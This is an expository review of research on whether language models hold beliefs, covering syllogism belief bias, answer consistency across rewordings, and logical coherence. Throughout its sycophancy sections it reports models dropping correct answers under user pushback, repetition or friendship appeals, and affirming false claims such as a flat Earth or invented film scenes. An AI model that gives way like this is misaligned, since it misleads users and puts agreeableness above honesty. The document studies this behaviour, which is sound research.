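Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared models with people on three kinds of reasoning problem. Both did better when the content matched the real world. The effect was small on the easiest task, simple inferences from one sentence to another, and considerably larger on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers".

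Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 later models on 160 syllogisms. In one invalid example, the premises are that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil, and the believable conclusion is that cars have engines. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted.

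That average partly reflects how often models answer "invalid" regardless of content. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words, and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Given the number of syllogisms of each type, a model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% where validity and believability agree and 26% where they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap (82% against 35%), recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "invalid". The results are easier to trust for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which all scored above 97% whether validity and believability agreed or conflicted, with gaps of less than two points.

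Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that called an invalid argument about birds and cows a classic example of valid deduction, apparently because its conclusion was true. Training a model to reason may help more. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, and found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias largely disappeared in Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning switched on.

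Belief bias is a weak argument against models having beliefs, because people have it too, and theirs comes from what they already believe about things like birds or cars. The comparison with people is less helpful for explaining models' errors with negation. Yoon and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people use the original meaning of a sentence to work out what "not" excludes, so knowing the answer helps them. The models Yoon and colleagues tested had more trouble avoiding an answer when it was strongly supported.

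Another reply is that the effects shrink as models improve. The syllogism results support this, but the negation results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer slightly more often than Gemma 3 27B, a much older open model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an earlier study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were no better at negation, and sometimes worse, until developers finetuned them to follow instructions. The paper also reports that models' accuracy changed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not".

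The strongest evidence of improvement comes from problems that nobody had solved before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The model can't have found the solution by repeating familiar wording, because no one had solved the problem. It still wrote its answer one probable token at a time, but after enough reasoning, probable tokens can form a new, correct answer.

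## Does a model give the same answer when the question is reworded?

Researchers test a model's consistency by asking the same question in several ways and counting how often the answers match. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked one way and Sydney when asked another, its answers depend on the wording as well as on what it has stored about Australia.

### Pairs of answers

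*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test that most later work builds on. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 relations. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___" express the same relation, so a consistent model should fill both blanks with the same network. A model's consistency on a relation is the share of pairs of that relation's patterns, over all subjects, for which it gives the same answer.

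Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only on relations with a single right answer, because a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one sentence and Bulgaria in another hasn't contradicted itself. They also made the model choose from a list of suitable names, such as cities for birthplaces, which makes agreement easier. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) keeps both rules in ParaRel*, an improved version of their dataset.

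BERT-large gave the right answer 48.1% of the time with the standard pattern for each relation, and its answers agreed in 61.1% of pairs of patterns. It gave the right answer with every pattern for only 29.5% of facts. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would be 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

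### Four kinds of accuracy

Suppose a researcher asks for Australia's capital in five different ways, and a model answers Canberra three times, Sydney once and Melbourne once. Five answers make ten pairs, and only the three pairs of Canberra answers agree, so pairwise agreement is 0.3. Average accuracy is 3/5, or 0.6. Any-correct accuracy is 1 because at least one answer is right, and all-correct accuracy is 0 because some answers are wrong.

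Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, applied these measures to 13 models, along with original accuracy, the score on the benchmark's own wording. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, threw out rewordings that shared too many words with the original, and kept the rest only if both GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, and a separate program that checks entailment accepted them. The models ran without random sampling.

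The table gives their results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Benchmark | Original | Average | Any-correct | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 70.0% |

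Faghih and colleagues also give a second all-correct figure for GSM8K, 87.2%, but the lower one fits their other results better. If 87.2% were right, GPT-4.1 would have both right and wrong answers on only 9.3% of questions (96.5 minus 87.2). Two randomly chosen wordings of a question could then be marked differently at most 4.65% of the time, half of 9.3%, but the reported rate is 8%.

Average accuracy stays close to original accuracy in all three rows, but results on individual questions change. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 originally got 38.3% of questions right, and its majority answer across the rewordings was right for 38.4%. The majority answer was not right for 11.3% of the questions the model had originally got right, and it was right for 7.2% of those it had originally missed. Because the model had missed more questions than it got right, each change affected a little over 4% of all questions,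 and the two nearly cancelled out.

Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family were generally more consistent. Letting a model reason before answering had mixed effects. With reasoning, the 32-billion-weight model's all-correct accuracy rose from 44.1% to 69.8% on TruthfulQA but fell from 1.6% to 0.8% on SimpleQA.

### Would the model have agreed with itself anyway?

In the Canberra example, only three pairs in ten agree, which looks like a strong effect of wording. But suppose that wording makes no difference, and that the model answers Canberra with probability 0.6, Sydney with probability 0.2 and Melbourne with probability 0.2 every time anyone asks. Two of its answers will agree with probability

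0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

even if the question is identical both times. Five answers from this model would contain three or fewer agreeing pairs about 41% of the time, so the example gives no evidence that rewording mattered. To show that it does, a researcher must also repeat the original question, and find that answers to different wordings agree less often than answers to the same one.

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers, led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, asked it whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true, ten times per hypothesis. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and checked the answers against the published findings.

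All ten answers were right for 66.3% of the hypotheses in 2024 and 72.9% in 2025, and all ten were wrong for 13.9% in both years. The model therefore gave the same verdict all ten times for 80.2% of the hypotheses in 2024 and 86.8% in 2025. For the other 13.2% in 2025, it gave both verdicts in response to the same prompt. If a rewording test found this much disagreement on similar questions, that would not show that wording had an effect.

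Cicek and colleagues emphasise that in 2025 the model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. It was wrong all ten times on about half of those, so the figure includes consistent errors as well as changing answers. The model's answers were also unanimous partly because it tended to answer "true". In 2025 it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support.

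The deterministic setting used by Faghih and colleagues removes the variation between repeats, but a baseline is still needed. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probabilities, almost any change to the prompt may change which one is more likely. This seems to have happened with GPT-3's answers about the Queensland mountain. In such cases, a changed answer shows that the two probabilities were close, and other rewordings might have changed it too.

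Testing only questions that a model first answered correctly can exaggerate the effect of rewording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, did this after training a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. On SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% of the selected questions wrong after one rewording and 26.0% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. But some of the original right answers will have been lucky. A model that always had a 60% chance of correctly answering "Canberra" would seem to lose 40% of its right answers when asked again in the same words. The rewordings were also chosen to cause errors, so ordinary users should see fewer.

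### Comparing whole distributions

Two wordings can produce the same top answer from quite different probabilities. Suppose that wording A gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and wording B gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Canberra comes first both times, so a test that compares top answers finds perfect agreement, although Sydney has become twice as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the distributions by adding up, over the possible answers x,

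KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) ln(A(x)/B(x))

Here the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.11. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and there is no upper limit. Divergence, too, needs a repetition baseline, because two batches of answers sampled from the same wording will usually differ a little by chance.

Correlation measures only whether the questions a model does worse on in one wording are also the ones it does worse on in another. If a model gives the correct answers to three questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and rewording lowers these to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is 1 even though every correct answer has become less likely. A high correlation therefore can't establish that wording has no effect, and researchers also need to look at how the probabilities change.

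In one experiment, rewording sentences changed models' probabilities but barely changed their accuracy. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested how well seven older models could classify the kind of causal claim made in more than 18,000 sentences from medical abstracts and rewordings of them. Accuracy was almost identical on the originals and the rewordings. The entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options, differed, and the Pythia models were less certain about the rewordings. However, most of the models scored about 25%, the rate expected by chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

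### Rewordings that ask something else

Rewording a question sometimes changes its meaning. For example, "Sydney" would be a good answer to "What is Australia's main city?" but not to "What is Australia's capital?" Faghih and colleagues had human annotators check about 1,250 of their rewordings, and the annotators agreed with the automatic filter in 92.4% of cases on GSM8K and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

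They then tightened the filter on GSM8K by also requiring GPT-5 to accept each rewording. GPT-4.1's original mark now differed from its majority mark on 2.0% of questions, down from 3.1%, so perhaps a third of its apparent instability came from poor rewordings. GPT-3.5's rate stayed at about 12.7%, so a few poor rewordings can distort a better model's score more.

The more a question's wording changes, the harder it is to keep its meaning. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7% of its rewordings but mostly produced near-copies of the question. Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording far more and kept the meaning in only 64.7%. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the meaning was kept, so these percentages could be somewhat off.

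### Wrong answers and refusals

Marking can make wrong answers look more consistent than they are. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues marked every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording and Melbourne under another, both replies are marked incorrect and the model counts as consistent. This probably helps explain why GPT-4.1-mini, which was wrong on about 80% of the questions, looked more consistent than the more accurate GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's mark for the original wording differed from its most common mark across wordings on 6.9% of questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1.

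Comparing a model's actual answers can show more inconsistency than comparing whether those answers are right or wrong. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K and found that its numerical answers to two wordings of a problem differed 42% of the time, while its right-or-wrong marks differed 23% of the time.

Refusals cause a similar distortion. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, and its mark changed on only 2.6% of questions when they were reworded. That consistency comes from declining, so it is almost no evidence of which facts the model has stored. Other models declined more often when the questions were reworded. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the reworded ones, and the extra refusals lower its accuracy without adding any false answers.

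The apparent benefit of a remedy that Faghih and colleagues tried also depends on how one treats refusals. They asked models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, and the share of right answers rose for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5 improved mostly by attempting more questions. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it was right less often on the questions it attempted.

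### The facts around a fact

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, proposed a score that also takes neighbouring facts into account, such as where Australia's Parliament sits. If p is how often a model gives the right answer to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it correctly answers m questions about related facts, then

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the model's scores on the neighbouring questions. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and gets three neighbouring questions right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The product of those three scores is 0.216, its cube root is 0.6, and S is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the model always got one of the neighbouring questions wrong, S would be 0 however well it did on the rest.

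Xu and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 facts with about eight neighbours each. In a pilot study, they added misleading text to the prompts for 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement across repeated attempts was therefore a poor guide to how firmly the model held its answers.

The neighbourhood score was a better predictor of whether a model would keep its correct answers. On facts that Qwen3 had always answered correctly, misleading messages from simulated peers lowered its accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. The other three models showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues take a high score as a sign of a structured belief and a low one as a sign of isolated memorisation. Familiarity could explain part of the difference,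 because a model trained on a lot of text about a person or place will tend to answer both the main question and its neighbours correctly.

The formula also counts only correct answers, so a model that always treated Sydney as the capital would score 0 even though its answers were consistent.

### Across languages

Translating a question also rewords it, and a model that correctly names the capital of Australia in English might not do so in Indonesian. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applies ParaRel's method to models trained on many languages, using paraphrased patterns such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". Researchers can compare a model's answers within each language or between languages, and the model might be consistent on one comparison but not the other.

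When a model answers the same question in two languages, a program that matches spellings would count "Vienna" and "Wien" as a disagreement, although they are the same answer. A fact may also appear often in one language's texts and seldom in another's, and models recall frequent facts better. Low agreement between languages could therefore mean that the model learned the fact only in association with one language's words, or that it stored the fact but the other language is a weaker cue for recalling it. Faghih and colleagues left other languages to future work, so their results don't show how much this matters for recent models.

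### Training for consistency

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compares versions of RoBERTa, an early model related to BERT, pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens. It reports that the versions trained on more text were both more accurate and more consistent across rewordings. Elazar and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistency to BERT's training, which made it more consistent even on relations it hadn't trained on.

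Yu and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult rewordings and then tested it on rewordings written by DeepSeek-V3. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, and its average accuracy rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. It also answered more questions correctly in every wording on PopQA, a dataset it hadn't trained on. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly became more consistent at giving answers it could already give. However, the share of SimpleQuestions questions it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%, either because it made fewer lucky guesses or because it lost access to some facts.

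Xu and colleagues trained models to keep the same answer in different contexts. They report that new facts learned this way were about 30% less brittle than those learned with other training methods.

### What a low score shows

When a model answers only some wordings of a question correctly, Faghih and colleagues take the fact to be stored but hard to retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer when thousands of cities are possible. But a model that is guessing Australia's capital will choose from a few well-known Australian cities. If each guess had a one-in-five chance of being "Canberra", the model would have a 67% chance of giving that answer at least once in five attempts.

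All-correct accuracy errs in the other direction, because occasional slips can make a model look much less knowledgeable than it is. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently for each wording, will get all nine wordings of a question right only about 63% of the time, and testing more wordings would lower the score further.

If a model gets a fact wrong under every wording, that is evidence, though not proof, that it hasn't stored the fact. BERT-large answered every wording incorrectly for 34.3% of the facts in ParaRel, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models lacked much of this knowledge. They may well have been right about such small models. But Calderon and colleagues later found that much larger models could supply facts in one setting that they failed to recall in another, so a model that fails every wording could still have the fact in its weights.

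A high score doesn't show that the model draws all its answers from one stored fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses different mechanisms to name a banana's colour and to check a claim about it, and a model could likewise answer several wordings correctly through separate associations. Low scores matter more to the question of belief. If a model can produce "Canberra" only when the prompt contains the right cue, it can't use the fact as a premise whenever it is relevant, which many philosophers require of a belief.

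## Does a model keep its answer when the conversation changes?

Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The objection becomes part of the context but doesn't change the weights, so a model that switches to Sydney will probably name Canberra again in a new chat.

### When a change of answer is reasonable

Changing an answer can be reasonable. People should revise their beliefs when they meet good evidence, and a user's objection can be evidence because users are sometimes right. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an objection should count. Suppose a model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones (invented figures). An objection is then eight times as likely if the answer is wrong, so the odds fall to 19 to 8 and the credence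 to about 0.70. The model has reason to check its answer, but Canberra is still more likely to be right than wrong.

If the user repeats the objection, the model's credence should hardly move. Someone convinced that the capital is Sydney will say so again whether or not it is true, so the repetition adds almost no new evidence. A page from Parliament's website is evidence about Australia's capital, but a threat to end the chat is not. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth "sycophancy".

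### What a test has to control

Researchers measuring sycophancy have to keep evidence out of the user's objections. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a protocol that sends the same objection in turns 2 through 5. The protocol counts the model as giving way whenever it abandons the position it held in its previous reply, so a model can give way at turn 2, partly recover at turn 3 and give way again at turn 4. It discards debates in which the model didn't defend its position to begin with.

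When the user does give a reason, the model may be right to accept it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) controls for this by presenting the same counterargument either as a user's reply to the model's answer or alongside that answer, as one of two arguments to judge. If the model accepts the counterargument more often as a reply, the difference comes from the conversation, not the quality of the argument.

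How often a model gives in also depends on how a study defines giving in. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, counts a model as giving in only if its central medical claim shifts towards the false one, so softening its tone or adding caveats doesn't count. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the model must explicitly accept that the user was right.

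Like a test of rewording, a test of sycophancy needs a baseline, here one in which the user doesn't object. It should also include cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score.

### Repetition and disagreement

In a study published in Scientific Reports, University of Arizona researchers tested seven models, all since replaced by newer ones, by repeating 100 false statements up to 50 times each in the same conversation. According to Digital Trends, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions, and it affirmed a false statement in 12.3% of all interactions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed one in 0.08%. That is four replies in about 5,000, too few to learn much about when Claude gives way, but repetition alone rarely changed its answer.

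DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% under repetition to 22.2% when the prompts became argumentative. Its sarcastic replies were hard to classify, so the 22.2% figure is doubtful. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's own account, that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the evidence that models recall rare facts less reliably. Some models also went back and forth on the same statement, which the researchers called reverberation.

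Repetition affects people as well. In two experiments, *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* had people read trivia statements up to 27 times and rate their truth a week later. The more often people had seen a statement, the truer they rated it, and the second exposure raised ratings the most. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that a single repetition makes a sceptical claim seem slightly truer even to people who accept climate science. Being swayed by repetition therefore doesn't rule out having beliefs, though rating a claim slightly truer is a much smaller change than reversing an answer.

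A University College London study for UNESCO, released at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, found larger effects from disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models answered about 90% of neutral climate questions correctly but moved away from the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that all 15 models gave way at some point, but it describes the eight in ten as the share of changed answers that changed at the first mild objection.

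The second version fits the other numbers better. If models had given up 80% of their right answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points, but IBTimes UK reports a fall of 31 to 35 points after repeated objections. The models lost a little over a third of their right answers, which is still a lot when the subject is established science.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of pressure. Models didn't retreat from the scientific consensus when users signalled doubt about it. But some held firm only by accident, and did not do so on other subjects or in later turns. The researchers found these models by examining how each one internally represented the user's scepticism, and concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify them.

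How a user phrases a claim also affects whether a model follows it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of expressing a belief, differing in features such as tone and certainty, on 16 open models. Some phrasings persuaded models more consistently than others. Larger models followed the user's claim less often than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions followed it less often than base models, which have only been through pretraining.

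In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried several persuasive strategies on six models over multiple turns. The smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes of answer at the first attempt. Models gave way sooner when asked to state their confidence, although the researchers had expected this to make them firmer. This may be because a model that writes "I am 80% confident" has put a doubt into the context, and later replies build on it. Further training against persuasion brought GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%.

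### Trying to talk a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models hold any commitments the way people hold their most basic ones. People usually go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even when they can't refute a clever sceptic, and assume that the argument has a flaw. Too much else depends on arithmetic for them to give it up over one lost argument.

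The researchers opened each conversation with one of five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected the claim, they argued that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, turned its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its manner of arguing. None of these tactics gave evidence about the claim itself. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

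All eight models from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough for each of them. Some of the eight models from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted those appeals. They too gave way after the researchers argued that a system unable to verify its own reasoning can't justify rejecting any claim, and then attacked how the models defended themselves. No model conceded the argument but kept the belief, as a person might.

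The study shows that such conversations exist, but not how common they are. The researchers ran each one five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any run. A model with a one-in-ten chance of giving way in each run would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five. They also describe the procedure inconsistently. In one description, every model gets the same 20 prompts, and the conversation continues whatever the model answers. In another, the prompts depend on the model's replies, and the conversation stops when the model gives way. The number of turns a model lasted is therefore a rough measure of its resistance.

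Some of the marking also seems harsh. In the supplement to an earlier version, Sokol and colleagues count a reply from DeepSeek Reasoner as giving way on 2 + 2 = 5, although the reply describes what it accepts as commitments within the dialogue, not claims about the outside world. The prompt asked for "faithful leaning", meaning trust in the user over the training data. In 12 of the 19 cases in which a model gave way, this was the first strategy to succeed. The supplement also reports that GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of its 65 turns, or thirteen per claim if they were evenly divided. It gave way on the Moon landing only after the researchers assigned it a friendly personality, and even then it lowered its credence to 50% and did not call the landing fake.

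Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five commitments were not core beliefs under these conditions. They didn't test people in the same conversations, and a person pressed for twenty turns to say that the Earth is flat might also say it, if only to end the discussion. They also didn't test whether models give up less important facts more easily, which would show whether a model protects some answers more than others.

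### Reading alone

Text can change a model's answers even when nobody is arguing with it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them a long task, and then asked again. In some tasks, another model argued with them about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In others, the models read books of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did research online, and then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control.

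The researchers also measured behaviour by having the models choose between actions that implied a position. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, with the percentage of actions that changed in brackets. The persuasion column gives results for arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 (40.6) | 72.7 (43.3) | 13.5 (10.1) | 1.7 (9.9) |
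| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 (40.0) | 27.2 (37.8) | 18.4 (17.8) | 10.6 (14.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 (17.8) | 24.4 (19.4) | 6.7 (15.6) | 5.3 (10.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 (23.9) | 37.8 (25.0) | 12.2 (9.1) | 10.1 (8.1) |

The debate figures are hard to interpret because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a good argument might justify changing position. GPT-5 changed its position most often when the other model cited facts. But it also changed 64.4% of its positions when the other model cited the views of high-status people, only about eight points less than for facts. Someone weighing evidence on a moral question would usually give those views much less weight.

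In the reading experiment, Grok 4 changed the most, with 27.2% of its stated positions shifting, and models generally moved in the political direction of the text. The main comparison doesn't measure how often answers change when a question is simply repeated, but GPT-5 seems to change few answers by chance, since only 1.7% of its stated positions changed after research.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the books' arguments were responsible for the changes. They selected six works and ten survey topics and hid the sentences most relevant to each topic. With the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions whether it read the full text or a version without the 200 most relevant sentences. It had apparently picked up the text's general outlook and answered accordingly. A person might also absorb an outlook from a long book, but would rarely reverse a view on abortion after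 reading one with the passages about abortion removed.

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) states that models with higher capacity often shift more, while Du and colleagues found that larger models follow the user less. Both can be true. Du and colleagues tested users' claims against facts about the world, and a large model usually has a well-established answer to a factual question. On a political question it may have only a weak leaning, and a more capable model makes better use of a long text, so it may shift more.

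### No commitment, or an overridden one

One interpretation of these results is that the model was never committed to its answer. "Canberra" was the most probable answer to the question, and after three objections "You're right, it's Sydney" became more probable. The reading experiment supports this interpretation, because a model has no reason to please a book by agreeing with it. Base models also followed users' claims more than instruction-trained models did, even though nobody had trained them to please users.

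On the other reading, the model has a stable answer, but its training to please overrides it. Sokol and colleagues cite research suggesting that the human raters whose rankings guide this training prefer replies that agree with them. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes models that invented film scenes after the user nudged them, and quotes one of the researchers as saying a model can internally recognise a claim as false. If the model goes along with the claim anyway, its reply doesn't express what it has stored.

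Models sometimes return to the right answer after giving a wrong one, which also supports the second reading. Gemini 3 Pro told Sokol and colleagues that evolution is false, but when they demanded that it say so again without caveats, it refused and called its earlier statement inaccurate. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. These recoveries show that the models still had the right answers stored, which doesn't necessarily mean they were committed to them.

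The behavior of the friendly version of GPT-5.2 is consistent with either reading. Sokol and colleagues argue that a person's core beliefs survive a change in outward manner, so a model whose firmness depends on its assigned personality has no core beliefs. But an instruction to be agreeable could equally have overridden a commitment the model already had. Developers have trained newer models to resist pressure, but this doesn't matter much because, as Sokol and colleagues accept, a commitment that came from later training could be as central as any other.

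A better test would look at what else changes with the answer. Suppose a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a visitor then asks where to go to watch Parliament. If the model still says Canberra, the agreement was superficial, but if it says Sydney, the concession has affected its other answers too. Similarly, after GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it explained the horizon and day and night in ways that fit a flat Earth. Sokol and colleagues point out that a model that was only supposing the Earth is flat could write the same explanation.

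## Do a model's answers fit together logically and as probabilities?

A model can give the same answer however a user words a question, and keep that answer under pressure, but still contradict itself on a related question. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) quotes a question-answering system that agreed oxygen is colourless and then gave its colour as blue. The system also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, but when asked for the colour of the gas that plants produce, it answered green.

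Coherence tests look for conflicts like these between answers to different questions. Researchers can run them without knowing which answer is right, because some of these answers must be wrong whatever colour oxygen is.

### Implications

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, finetuned small models of about 100 million weights to classify claims as true or false. They tested the models on pairs of claims in which the first entails the second, such as that a viper is a vertebrate and that a viper has a brain. When the models got the first claim right, they also got the second right 85.6% of the time.

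It also follows that an animal without a brain can't be a vertebrate, so a model that rejects "A viper has a brain" should reject "A viper is a vertebrate." The models followed this rule, the contrapositive, only 16.5% of the time.

These two scores are close to what a model would get if it never connected the claims. Suppose a model classifies 85% of claims correctly and makes its mistakes at random. It will get the entailed claim right 85% of the time, and when it gets that claim wrong, it will reject the first claim only 15% of the time. The high forward score may therefore reflect how many facts the models had learned, not an ability to infer one from another. Hase and colleagues concluded that their models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

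BeliefBank measures coherence over a large set of rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A rule applies when the model accepts its "if" part, and the model breaks it by rejecting the "then" part. The score is

consistency = 1 − (number of rules broken / number of rules that apply)

Kassner and colleagues tested a question-answering model called Macaw on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, linked by 2,612 rules, and it scored about 72%. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A model that rejected every statement would break none of the simple rules, because none would apply, so the researchers added reverse rules to prevent this. Under one such rule, something with a tail must be a dog, a cat or one of the other animals with tails.

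Accuracy affects all these scores. True statements never contradict one another, so a model that always answered correctly would be coherent even if it looked up each answer separately. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and scoring whether a model's choice stays the same after the text continues. In an invented example, a story might leave open whether a traveller goes to Canberra, Perth or Hobart, and the model is asked to choose. If it chooses Canberra, it should still choose Canberra when asked later in the story.

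Greater size alone did not make models more consistent on this test, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did. The models with this extra training also made more logical errors, so sticking to a choice and reasoning correctly from it seem to be partly separate abilities.

### Probabilities that have to add up

Models can also state how likely something is, and probability theory restricts which numbers can go together. Two of its rules are

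P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

In the second rule, the cases in which both A and B happen are counted twice on each side, once in each term. If 60% of days are rainy, 50% are cold and 40% are both, then 70% must be rainy or cold, because 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.7.

Anyone who breaks these rules can lose money for certain. Suppose a bookmaker sells one ticket that pays 1 if A happens and another that pays 1 if it doesn't. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay 0.7 for the first ticket and 0.5 for the second. It pays 1.2 for the pair, but exactly one of them pays 1, so it loses 0.2 whatever happens. If it had given them 0.5 and 0.3, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 0.8 and collect 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. (The argument assumes that the model would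 bet at the probabilities it states, which is a separate question.)

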